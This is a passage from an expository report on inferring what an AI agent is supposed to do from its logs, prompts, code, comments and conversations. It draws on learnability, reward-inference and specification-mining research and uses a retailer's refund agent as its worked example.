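Gold's result is easy to overstate. Johnson points out that its standard for learning requires an exactly correct answer under every possible order of examples, and compares the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which does not stop anyone from building useful calculators. Chater and Vitányi, in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, present positive results about learning from positive evidence. A learner can also produce good behaviour without identifying the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that for any countable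 collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually generate only new, valid sequences. An agent might therefore issue acceptable refunds indefinitely while nobody can tell where the limits lie. Producing the full range of valid sequences is harder, and according to *Representative Language Generation* (2025), the strongest version of that task is as hard as identification.

The retailer is worse off than Gold's learner in two ways. Gold assumed that every example was correct, but some of the 1,000 logged refunds may be mistakes. He also assumed that every acceptable run would eventually appear, but no escalation can appear while the tool is broken. Cho and colleagues, whose traces include failed runs, are careful to state that they recover the automaton of the observed traces, not the one that generated them.

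### Asking a teacher

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, changed the setting by letting the learner ask questions. The lecture notes in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain her algorithm, L*. A teacher answers two kinds of question:

- Membership: is this sequence in the language?
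- Equivalence: is this draft machine correct? If not, the teacher supplies a sequence that it gets wrong.

Suppose the head of customer service is the teacher and wants an identity check before any refund. The learner first asks about single calls and finds that a lookup, a check or an escalation is acceptable alone, but an immediate refund is not. Its first draft is the simplest machine that fits these answers, which never issues a refund. The teacher rejects this draft and gives a counterexample, the run V R (a check followed by a refund). A refund is therefore wrong at the start but acceptable after V, so the learner adds a state for "identity checked", and its second draft is correct.

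L* always finishes, and fairly quickly. If the smallest correct machine has *m* states, the alphabet has *k* symbols and the longest counterexample has *n* symbols, it needs at most *m* equivalence questions and this many membership questions:

m²(1 + k) + m · log₂ n

The machine in the example has three states (not yet checked, checked, and rule broken). With four tools and a counterexample of two calls, the limit is 48 membership questions and three drafts.

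This teacher has to be someone who can decide what is acceptable. The agent can't fill that role, because testing it on new requests would only show more of what it does. A person who can decide what is acceptable can also judge runs that never happened and so aren't in the logs, such as one where the agent passes a $900 request to a human.

Equivalence questions are the weak point, because few managers could inspect a state machine and certify that it matches their wishes in every case. They would more likely approve a draft because they had found nothing wrong with it, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The retailer cannot rely on membership questions alone either, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain. L* also assumes that the teacher already has a settled and consistent answer to every question,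 but a manager who has never thought about refunds to gift-card customers will have to decide on the spot.

### Goals and competence

A different problem remains even if someone knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for each situation. They split it into a reward function R, which represents what someone wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour with whatever skill or bias it has. The pair fits the behaviour if:

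p(R) = π

Their paper is about inferring people's preferences from people's behaviour. Applied to the refund agent, R is what the retailer wants, and p is everything between that and the agent's actions, including the prompt, the model and the tools. "Never escalates" then has at least four explanations:

| What the retailer wants (R) | How that becomes behaviour (p) |
|---|---|
| No human should handle a refund | Everything works as intended |
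| A human should handle refunds above $200 | The escalation tool is broken |
| Nothing in particular | The agent acts the same way whatever anyone wants |
| A human should handle every refund | The agent always does the opposite |

Never escalating is a policy the retailer chose in the first row, but a failure in the second. The logs are identical in all four cases. Running the agent in more settings would not necessarily help, because the unknown planner could account for its behaviour there too.

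Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. Their proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Preferring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the third and fourth rows, silly as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Given a program for the simplest planner p and goal R that fit the behaviour, a short extra instruction applies p to R and produces the policy π. A few more lines turn π into the pair "no goal, and a planner that always outputs π". That silly pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

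The same argument works for a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, combined with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, whenever the agent skipped an identity check or issued a refund without escalating it, the retailer wanted it to do so. Specification mining comes close to this explanation when it turns every regularity in the agent's behaviour into a rule.

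Simplicity doesn't settle the direction of the goal either. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts costs only two minus signs, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could give the true pair a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the silly ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of information to describe and that people disagree about what is rational.

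People still infer goals constantly, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer investigating an agent has an advantage over someone studying a person, because the engineer can inspect much of the planner. Opening the configuration file would reveal the broken tool and rule out the first row, in which everything works. It would not establish the second row, because the retailer might still never have wanted escalations.

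### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose everyone agrees that the agent is perfectly competent. Its behaviour still leaves its reward function partly undetermined, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, with unlimited samples, and let R* be the true reward. A learner can end up with any R′ for which:

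f(R′) = f(R*)

This ambiguity is harmless if all such R′ lead to the same answer to the question at hand. For instance, someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward function with the right optimal policies.

Assuring an agent also requires judging actions it didn't take, and the ambiguity there is much worse. Skalse and colleagues show that the runs of an optimal policy leave rewards almost unconstrained in situations the policy never visits. The main constraint is that those situations can't be rewarding enough to be worth visiting.

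What we can infer from the refund agent's logs depends on whether its tool for reaching a human worked. Suppose paying a $900 refund directly is worth 1 and having a human handle it is worth *x*. If the tool worked and a perfectly competent agent never used it, then *x* is at most 1. If the tool was broken, no run could reach a human, so the logs put no limit on *x*, which could be 1,000. The logs would be identical in both cases.

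Repairing the tool doesn't make the old logs informative about escalation. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's consequences change, many kinds of data from the old environment put no limit on that action's expected reward in the new one. Before the repair, trying to escalate a refund led to an error, and now it leads to a human. A reward function inferred from the old logs could therefore give escalation a very high or very low expected reward after the repair. This strong result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as well as on the action itself.

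Different data would leave less undetermined. Skalse and colleagues find that if people compare pairs of short fragments of runs, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and people who make more mistakes when two fragments are close in value. Perfectly accurate comparisons would reveal less, because the error rate shows how strong each preference is. Escalation can't succeed while the tool is broken, so the reward for a successful escalation would stay undetermined during that time.

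### A stated goal as evidence

Extra assumptions can narrow these possibilities. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward function that a designer wrote down, which they call the proxy. They treat it as evidence about the true goal and not as its definition. The designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

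P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) ] ), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

Here w̃ is the proxy, w* is the true goal and M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. A run is ξ, φ(ξ) lists its relevant features, and w*ᵀφ(ξ) is its true value. The expectation covers the runs that the designer expects the proxy to produce, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

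P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

In words, a true goal is more credible if it would have made this proxy a sensible choice in that environment.

Suppose the prompt's author wrote "pay valid refunds quickly" when they could have added "but send refunds above $200 to a human". If the author pictured only small orders, both versions lead to the same behaviour on those orders, so we can't infer anything from the choice about large refunds. Now suppose the author knew that 8% of refunds exceed $200. Score a properly handled refund as 1, an unnecessary escalation as 0, and a large refund that wrongly skips a human as −10. With β = 5, an author who didn't want escalations would choose the short version about 60% of the time, and one who did would choose it about 1.2% of the time. Starting from even odds, the short prompt would make it about 98% likely that the author didn't want escalations.

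Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer pictured only grass, dirt and targets, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the proxy reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that used the inference treated the value of lava as unknown and, with cautious planning, mostly avoided it. The same caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

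The assumption suits a prompt or a help page better than it suits logs, because a person wrote the prompt with a purpose and a setting in mind. Even then, the retailer has to know the setting, and nobody recorded it. The formula also uses the behaviour the author expected, and an author who believed the escalation tool worked would have expected different runs from the ones in the logs.

Logs could help show intent if the author had read them and kept the prompt because the behaviour looked right. One approximation in the paper treats the proxy's behaviour in the designer's environment as expert demonstrations. For the refund agent, that would be reasonable for test runs someone reviewed before launch, but not for 1,000 runs nobody checked.

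### A world that people have arranged

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, need neither a stated goal nor a record of past actions. Their robot looks at a room in which a person, Alice, has been living and asks what preferences would explain its condition:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀

θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

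Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and θ describes Alice's preferences. The rule selects the θ that makes s₀ most probable, taking into account every way the room could have reached that state.

In the main example, an intact vase stands in the middle of a room. If Alice didn't care about the vase, and each of her ten trips through the room had an even chance of breaking it, it would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she took care to avoid it, its survival would be unsurprising. The robot infers that she wants the vase intact, although nobody said so.

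The method fails when the vase is far from any route Alice would take. The vase would then survive whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact and breaks it on the way to its own goal. Shah and colleagues also assume that the robot knows how the environment works and that somebody has already listed the relevant features.

The 80 unescalated refunds resemble the distant vase. With the tool broken, the probability of seeing no escalations is 1 whether or not the retailer wanted them, so the logs are not evidence either way. An algorithm that wrongly assumed staff had freely handled those refunds would find strong evidence that the retailer didn't want escalations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes this assumption explicit by treating the state of the world as a human choice. For example, an untrodden carpet is informative because people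 must have walked around it on purpose.

Humans may not need to be involved. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) applied the idea to simulated robots. From a few states produced by a policy already optimised for a task, the method learned to do the task fairly well. So a machine's behaviour can reveal a goal if the machine already pursues that goal competently. An assurance argument for the refund agent has to establish that the agent does this, so assuming it would make the evidence circular.

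The retailer may have better evidence from before it had an agent. If employees could pay refunds above $200 themselves but usually sent them to a manager, their records would be good evidence of a preference.

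## What can be inferred from prompts, code and documentation?

Besides their past decisions, the retailer's employees left evidence of what they wanted in a short prompt, the code around the agent and a help page about refunds. These written sources can contain information that logs don't, such as a limit that no customer has reached yet or the reason for a rule. They can also be vague, outdated or wrong.

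### What people write down for agents

Most of the available counts concern coding agents. Programmers give these agents standing instructions in a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they keep in the code repository. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of these files and distinguished 16 types of instruction. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, used their taxonomy a year later on 3,387 files. The share of files that covered each topic was:

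| Topic | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 75.9% | 59.1% |
| Architecture | 68.1% | 54.6% |
| Performance | 14.5% | 33.6% |
| Security | 14.8% | 29.9% |

Both studies found that programmers usually explain how to do the work but cover security much less often. The two columns don't show a trend, because the teams sampled different files and the later figures are averages that weight four file formats equally.

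In the later study, lists of things to do and not to do were the most common type of content, appearing in 81.2% of files. Only 18.8% of files named an owner or contact, and 26.6% explained when to update the file. Someone who doubts a rule will often have to look elsewhere to find out whom to ask.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They found no information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Twenty-five of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests, 16 had no clear statement of how they behave on other people's websites, and nine had no documented guardrails against harmful actions. Only four had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

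The developer may have a policy even if the field is blank, since Staufer and colleagues looked only at public information, but the retailer can't use a policy it can't see. Staufer and colleagues also note that when a business builds an agent on someone else's platform, neither side has full control or a full view of what the other contributed. The platform's owner can't foresee every use, so the retailer's own prompt may be the only place where anyone told the agent how to handle refunds.

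### Rules stated in a prompt

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built AgentPex, a tool that turns a prompt into a list of rules and checks an agent's runs against them. A language model reads the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, along with the descriptions of its tools. It then extracts four kinds of rule. A longer prompt for the refund agent might yield these:

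| Kind of rule | What it constrains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the agent tells the user, and in what form | Do not promise a refund before issuing it |
| Transition | The order of steps, or which steps go together | Verify identity before issuing a refund |
| Forbidden sequence | Which tool call may not follow which | Do not issue a second refund right after the first |
| Argument | The values that the agent passes to a tool | Every refund needs an order number and an amount |

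The model has instructions to extract only concrete rules that the text states, and to leave a category empty if it finds none. The same model then judges whether a run broke the rules, using a separate call for each kind of rule.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 runs from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Cho and colleagues also used. AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules from the airline prompt alone. In one run, a customer had seven reservations and wanted to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, so the benchmark, which checks the outcome, gave it a perfect 1.0. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100 because the agent had used four subjective or overly polite phrases and had four times written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbids.

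AgentPex also faulted the agent for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The other complaints rest on rules that AgentPex found in the prompt, but this one comes from a predicted plan. A language model reads the customer's task and predicts which tool calls the agent should make, and here it predicted a second lookup. That is a sensible inference about good practice, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. In an assurance argument, breaking a stated rule counts directly against the agent, but if the agent only departs from a predicted plan, someone still has to decide whether the plan was right.

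The overall score involves judgement too. AgentPex gives each of its checks a weight *w* of 3, 2 or 1 and combines their scores *S* like this:

overall score = min( lowest critical score, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

The output rules and the predicted plan always count as critical, with a weight of 3. Transition and argument rules have a weight of 2, and the predicted final state normally has a weight of 1. If only these five counted, a run that scored 0 on transitions and 100 on everything else would get an overall score of 900/11, or about 82, just below the 85 of the run with the polite phrases. Skipping an identity check would violate a transition rule. It would probably also deviate from the predicted plan, which would lower the score further. Prompts seldom rank their instructions by importance, so the retailer would have to set its own weights.

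The same problem affects the headline result. The benchmark gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a perfect score in 58 runs, 48 of which contained at least one procedural violation. But its most common violation by far was combining a message with a tool call, which would hardly bother a customer. It did this 449 times across all its runs. Another model, o4-mini, never did that, but it skipped a required identity check seven times.

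The extraction seems fairly reliable, although Sharma and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. Nine of ten sampled rules matched the prompt fully, and the tenth had lost a condition. Nine of ten sampled passages from the prompts appeared in the rules. A lost condition can matter a lot. For example, if the extraction dropped an exemption for signed-in customers, all 60 of the refund agent's unchecked refunds would count as violations.

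Extracting rules from a prompt has a great advantage over mining them from logs, because it can find rules the agent never followed. If the retailer's prompt had told the agent to escalate refunds above $200, AgentPex could have flagged all 80 large refunds, even though the agent escalated none of them. But the retailer's actual prompt is short, so extracting only its explicit rules would yield very little.

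Even an explicit instruction may not be a requirement. Sharma and colleagues describe agents that did simple sums themselves although the prompt told them to use a calculator tool. The developer may not mind if the sums are right. Sharma and colleagues note that developers lack a clear way to separate commands an agent must obey from advice, and suggest marking the difference in the prompt.

### Comments and descriptions of code

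Programmers also explain their intentions to each other, mostly in code comments. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) used language models to turn such explanations into postconditions, which are checks that must hold whenever a function finishes successfully.

In one Java library, a comment described a function as returning "a new line with reversed direction". The code lost precision, so the new direction could be slightly off. GPT-4 wrote a check that the new direction must be exactly the negative of the old one, which exposed the bug. It could write this check because the comment described what the function was for. A miner that drops a rule at the first counterexample would have discarded the check as soon as it saw an imprecise result.

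Endres and colleagues scored the postconditions in two ways. A postcondition counts as correct if a reference program, which they take to be right, satisfies it on every test. That isn't enough, because a check that is always true would pass as well. So they also had a language model write many versions of each program, kept the ones that differed from the reference on at least one test, and computed:

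completeness = wrong versions that fail the check / all wrong versions

For example, the postcondition "the refund never exceeds the price paid" would catch a version of the refund code that pays twice the price, but not one that pays the wrong customer. If those were the only two wrong versions, its completeness would be 1/2.

GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of a set of short Python exercises, and these caught up to 81% of the wrong versions of the code on average. On real Java projects, postconditions from language models caught 64 historical bugs. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), that was one in eight of the bugs in the benchmark, including some that Daikon had missed.

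The exercises were short and well described, so the 96% may not hold for agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal language for planning problems.

Both of Endres and colleagues' measures also rely on a program that is known to be right. The retailer has only the code that it wants to check. Lahiri, who calls the translation of informal intent into checkable specifications "intent formalization", regards this as the central obstacle, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". (An oracle, or test oracle, is whatever decides whether a result is right.)

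People need to be asked because ordinary language is ambiguous. One exercise was to write a function that removes numbers with duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could return 1, 2, 3, 4 or drop both twos and return 1, 3, 4. The second result was intended, but many programmers would expect the first. GPT-4 proposed a postcondition for each reading, and the description gave no way to tell which was right.

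The retailer's help page has the same weakness if it allows refunds "within 30 days", because the 30 days could start at purchase or at delivery. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that finds cases where the possible readings give different results and asks the user about them. A good question for the retailer would be whether to refund an order delivered 10 days after purchase and returned 35 days after purchase. A yes would rule out counting from purchase. This is one of Angluin's membership questions, chosen so that the answer eliminates a reading. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

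A test that a person wrote before launch can answer such a question when the logs cannot, without anyone having to ask it. If an engineer at the retailer had written a test requiring the agent to refuse a refund on day 31, that would be good evidence that the engineer wanted a 30-day limit, even if no customer had ever requested a refund on day 31.

### The conversation behind the code

People increasingly produce code by talking to an AI assistant, so the transcript may be the fullest record of what they wanted. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) presents a method for recovering a specification from such a conversation and the resulting code change. A language model writes down the purpose of the change, the essential design decisions, any facts that another programmer could not discover from the existing code, and a list of required behaviours.

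To test the specification, a second agent that has seen neither the conversation nor the new code builds the change again from the specification alone. Its version then gets a score out of six:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of conditions met + 1 if the whole matches the intent

On 72 real tasks from a company's internal coding sessions, the recovered specifications had a mean score of 5.06, compared with 4.23 for the summaries developers had written for code review. One task concerned a tool that deletes leftover records. The developer's summary described the main idea well but didn't mention that the tool must report a failed read separately from a failed deletion. The agent working from the summary treated the two failures as one, while the agent given the recovered specification reported them separately.

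The conditions in the score are yes-or-no checks, such as whether the tool counts the two failures separately. Paltenghi and Chandra drew them from the conversation, the code change and the developer's summary, but not from the recovered specification, because testing a specification against conditions drawn from it would be circular. They also tried the checks on code from unrelated tasks. Only 1.4% of that code met the conditions, so the conditions seem to capture what was specific to each task. But 51.4% of it passed the tests, many of which check little more than whether a program builds. A project can therefore have many tests that contain hardly any information about what its code is meant to do.

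A high score still shows mainly that the specification is good enough to reproduce the accepted code. In a variant that kept more implementation detail, the specifications contained 62.6% of the code's distinctive words instead of 38.6%, and the mean score rose to 5.55. Another variant reached 5.74 by using a language model to rewrite weak specifications. The model was given the original code and the conditions that had failed, and Paltenghi and Chandra kept the best result from several rounds against the same conditions. These scores would not reveal a mistake that the developer had accepted. Paltenghi and Chandra treat the developer's prompts, corrections and accepted results as a sufficient expression of the requirements, and acknowledge that a vague session yields a weak specification.

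Corrections are probably the most valuable part of the transcript, because they show what the developer looked at and rejected. A transcript can also include the developer's reasons. If an engineer at the retailer had told a coding assistant to "allow 45 days, since people return Christmas presents late", the transcript would explain the mismatch with the help page, whereas the code would contain only the number.

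### When only the program is left

Often no one has kept a conversation, and the comments are few. Macedo and Costa (2026), in *Reversa*, address this situation for old software. Their system divides the work among several AI agents. Some map the program and look for business rules, one writes the specification, and another goes back to the code to check doubtful claims. Every claim gets one of three marks:

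- Confirmed: there is direct evidence in the code or in another artifact that someone can check.
- Inferred: names or recurring patterns suggest it.
- Gap: the agents could not determine it safely, so a person has to.

Reversa was tried on a cash machine's COBOL program, which had no automated tests. It produced 517 claims and marked 490 as confirmed, 24 as inferred and three as gaps. Counting an inferred claim as half a confirmed one gives a confidence index of (490 + 12) / 517, or 97.1%. The index doesn't measure accuracy, because Reversa assigned the marks itself and no outsider audited them.

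Macedo and Costa also listed ten gaps for the project as a whole. People resolved all three critical gaps, each with a documented decision, and two of the three moderate ones. The system had access to all the code but still had to leave the most serious questions to a person. This was a small educational project with one stakeholder, so it provides little evidence of how hard such decisions would be in a large company.

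Behaviour that Reversa marks as "confirmed" may not be intended. For the retailer, Reversa would probably confirm that the agent pays refunds for up to 45 days, since a line of code proves it, but that line doesn't show that anyone wanted 45 days. Tests that a language model writes from the code have the same weakness, as the model may copy the code's faults into them.

Code reveals more than logs about what the agent can do, because it contains limits that no customer has tested and branches that no run has taken. If the latest refund in the logs went out on day 41, a tool that mines rules from them would probably report a limit of 41 days, but the code would show that the limit is 45.

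Even without the source code, people can learn more by experimenting than by reading old logs. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a program's documentation and let it run the program but not read the code. The agent had to write a specification, so it tried extreme inputs, provoked errors and combined options that the documentation described only separately. A second agent then used the specification to rebuild the program from scratch.

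Chen and colleagues tested this method on 200 command-line programs with four language models. With every model, it raised the average share of hidden tests passed compared with agents that explored and programmed in one go. The relative increase ranged from 6.9% to 21.3%, and the strongest model's share rose from 59.0% to 65.1%. Writing the findings down seems to have helped in itself. In one run without a specification, the agent read a list of a program's function groups early on, never returned to six of them, and failed 126 tests as a result.

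Even with deliberate exploration, the agents' experiments reached only about 58% to 60% of the lines of code. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests and traced 40% of them to the specification, which omitted the behaviour in 10% of the tests, described it wrongly in 4% and was too imprecise in 26%. For example, a specification might record that bad input causes an error but not which error code the program returns. Another 52% of the failures came from agents that had a correct specification but did not follow it.

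The retailer could experiment in the same way by calling the escalation tool directly in a test environment. Within seconds it would get an error message revealing a fault that doesn't appear in 1,000 logs. The refund agent itself is harder to explore than Chen and colleagues' command-line programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may give different outputs, so the retailer would have to repeat each experiment several times.

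Experiments of this kind can't show that the program is right, because the original program's behaviour is the standard for every test. If the original had a bug, a perfect rebuild would have the same bug. That standard is appropriate when the goal is a faithful copy, but the retailer wants to know whether its agent should behave as it does.

### When the sources disagree

Sources may conflict with each other, as the help page (30 days) and the code (45 days) do. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in repositories with more than one context file. They found that 62 pairs (16.1%) would lead an agent to behave differently depending on which file it read. In an app called Dawarich, for instance, the instruction in one file was to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, and in the other with a tool called Biome. No pair was strictly contradictory,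 since an agent could always follow both sections. Some differences may be intentional, because half of all the pairs concerned different parts of a repository.

The best evidence on which source to believe when they conflict comes from *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007), which compared comments with code in four large programs, including the Linux operating system and the Mozilla browser. Its tool extracted 1,832 rules from comments about where a programmer may call particular functions and when code must hold a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The tool then searched the code for violations and found 60 real inconsistencies, though 38.8% of its reports were false alarms.

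Tan and colleagues classified 33 of the 60 mismatches between comments and code as bugs, where the comment was right, and 27 as bad comments, where the code was right. They relied partly on rules of thumb and were certain only about the 19 that the programs' developers had confirmed (12 bugs and seven bad comments).

Always trusting the code over the comments would have been right in only seven of the 19 confirmed cases (37%). According to one comment in Linux, callers of a certain function must hold a lock. One caller did not, and the developers fixed the code. Trusting the code in that case would have meant treating a bug as intended behaviour.

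Always believing the written description would have done better, because it was right in 12 of 19 cases (63%). With so few cases, the true share could easily be half, and the figure for all 60 inconsistencies is 55%. In Mozilla, another comment described a lock as necessary when the code no longer needed it. When Tan and colleagues reported this, a developer replied that the comment should have been removed.

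Agreement between sources is reassuring only if the sources are independent. Another comment in Mozilla gave the wrong command for freeing a piece of memory. A programmer elsewhere in the project followed it and introduced a bug, so the comment and the code agreed but were both wrong. Similarly, if the writer of the retailer's help page had copied the number of days from the code, a match between the page and the code would have proved very little.

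Believing the newer source gives the right answer in more of these cases. Mozilla's comment about the lock was out of date, so the newer code was right. Tan and colleagues think that many bugs arise when programmers change an assumption and update some of the code and its comments, but leave older code as it was. In those cases the newer comment is right. But a recent edit can also be a mistake. If an engineer changed 30 to 45 last month, the retailer can't tell from the date alone whether the change was deliberate, though it might be able to tell from the note the engineer saved with the change.

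The retailer could also adopt the stricter limit and stop refunds after 30 days while it investigates. This would protect its money, but would wrongly turn customers away if the 45 days were a deliberate grace period. Following the stricter reading of Mozilla's outdated comment would have meant adding a lock that nobody needed. Strictness can make sense as a temporary measure when the looser behaviour could do serious harm, but a refund made two weeks past the limit seems unlikely to do so.

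None of these policies can replace a decision by someone with the authority to make it, but the retailer can narrow that decision. Both sources allow refunds up to day 30 and neither allows them after day 45, so only days 31 to 45 are in dispute. The retailer can provisionally test the agent on refund requests outside that period and record the disputed days as a gap, together with both sources.

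How customers read the help page also matters. If they read it as a promise of at least 30 days, the longer limit in the code is consistent with that promise. If the page gave the longer limit and the code the shorter one, the agent would refuse refunds that the page had promised, and customers would be angry whichever limit the retailer had intended.

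## Do inferred specifications turn existing behaviour into the standard?

Suppose the retailer gives up looking for its original intentions and adopts whatever the agent already does as the standard. An engineer mines the 1,000 logs, keeps every rule with 100% support and calls the list a specification. The agent obeys every rule on the list for another month, and the engineer tells management that it meets its specification in every run.

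That is accurate, but one of the rules is "never escalate a refund", and the agent follows it because the escalation tool is still broken. The engineer is relying on circular evidence, which is evidence that a system meets a specification drawn from its own behaviour. The rules may describe the agent well, but it is a mistake to report that the agent matches them as if this showed that it does what somebody wanted.

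### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how little such a pass is worth. Let F mean that the agent has a fault and S that it is sound:

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) · P(F) / [ P(pass | F) · P(F) + P(pass | S) · P(S) ]

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault before any testing. Rules mined from a faulty agent's logs describe the fault along with everything else, so a faulty agent passes its own rules as easily as a sound agent passes its own. If both always pass, the chance of a fault after a pass is:

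1 × 0.1 / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 10%

The answer is still 10%. It would also be 10% if both kinds of agent passed 70% of the time, because only the ratio between the two pass rates matters. Adding more rules of this kind doesn't help. On the logarithmic scale that Bloomfield and Rushby use to weigh evidence, each pass counts for zero, so passing a hundred such rules also counts for zero.

Now suppose that someone checks the agent against a standard that doesn't come from its behaviour. This check catches 80% of faults and never fails a sound agent, so a faulty agent passes only 20% of the time:

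0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

This pass is informative because many faulty agents would have failed.

Mined rules can still detect faults that arise after the mining. Suppose this month's logs show the agent looking up the order before every refund, and a rule is mined from that pattern. If next month the agent starts issuing refunds without the lookup, it will break the rule. A pass is therefore some evidence against new faults, but not against faults that were already there when the rules were mined.

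A pass can even be evidence that the agent is faulty. If the retailer did want a human to see large refunds, a repaired agent would break the rule "never escalate a refund", while the broken one would obey it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being faulty, and that faulty agents always pass a set of rules while sound agents pass it half the time. A pass then raises the chance of a fault to about 18%.

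The engineer might try to avoid circularity by mining the rules from 800 of the logs and testing them on the other 200. This can catch rules that only fit quirks of the sample. For example, "no refunds after day 41" would fail if a refund in those 200 went out on day 43. But the escalation tool was broken throughout, so "never escalate a refund" holds in all 200. Held-out runs test whether the agent behaves consistently, so a rule that reflects a consistent fault can still pass. Cho and colleagues' state machines fitted held-out runs almost perfectly, whether or not the runs had succeeded.

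### Tests that copy the code

The same problem arises when a language model writes tests for existing code. A test runs code and compares the result with an expected result, usually written as an assertion. The code is often the most detailed source available to the model for working out the expected result.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined this with code from 24 open-source Java repositories. They showed a model a method and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In one condition the method was the original, and in another they had injected a small fault. The assertion was correct for the original program in both conditions, so a model that judged by the method's purpose should have accepted it equally often. With the surrounding code and documentation included, the models accepted it at these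 rates:

| Model | Original code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (later replication) | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model was more likely to reject a correct assertion when the code was wrong. The first four models are old, but the newer GPT-5-mini had the largest drop in performance, even though it did best on correct code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. One model rejected a correct assertion on the grounds that the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code it was given.

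The models did use other clues when they had them. A developer had named one test shouldThrowForExistingPath, which largely describes the intended behaviour. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced such names with test0 and var0, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15.4 percentage points.

In this experiment, the models mostly judged assertions and wrote their own only for correct code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) had five models write tests for programs known to be faulty. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests the model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program.

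Adding the description to the code improved results by only 1.9 percentage points on average, so the models seem to have made little use of the description when they also had the code. Even deliberately vague descriptions did better on their own than a full description with the code. The retailer's short prompt might therefore be a better basis for tests than its much more detailed code.

The tests written from descriptions detected more faults, even though they often triggered the fault less frequently than the other tests. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program give a different result from the correct one. The advantage of the tests written from descriptions therefore probably lay in their expected results. A test can trigger a fault and still miss it if its author copied the expected result from the faulty program.

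In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each. They asked five models to write an oracle, in the form of a small program, from the requirement and the method's signature, without seeing the code. They then compared these oracles with their own reference version of the requirement and with the library's actual behaviour.

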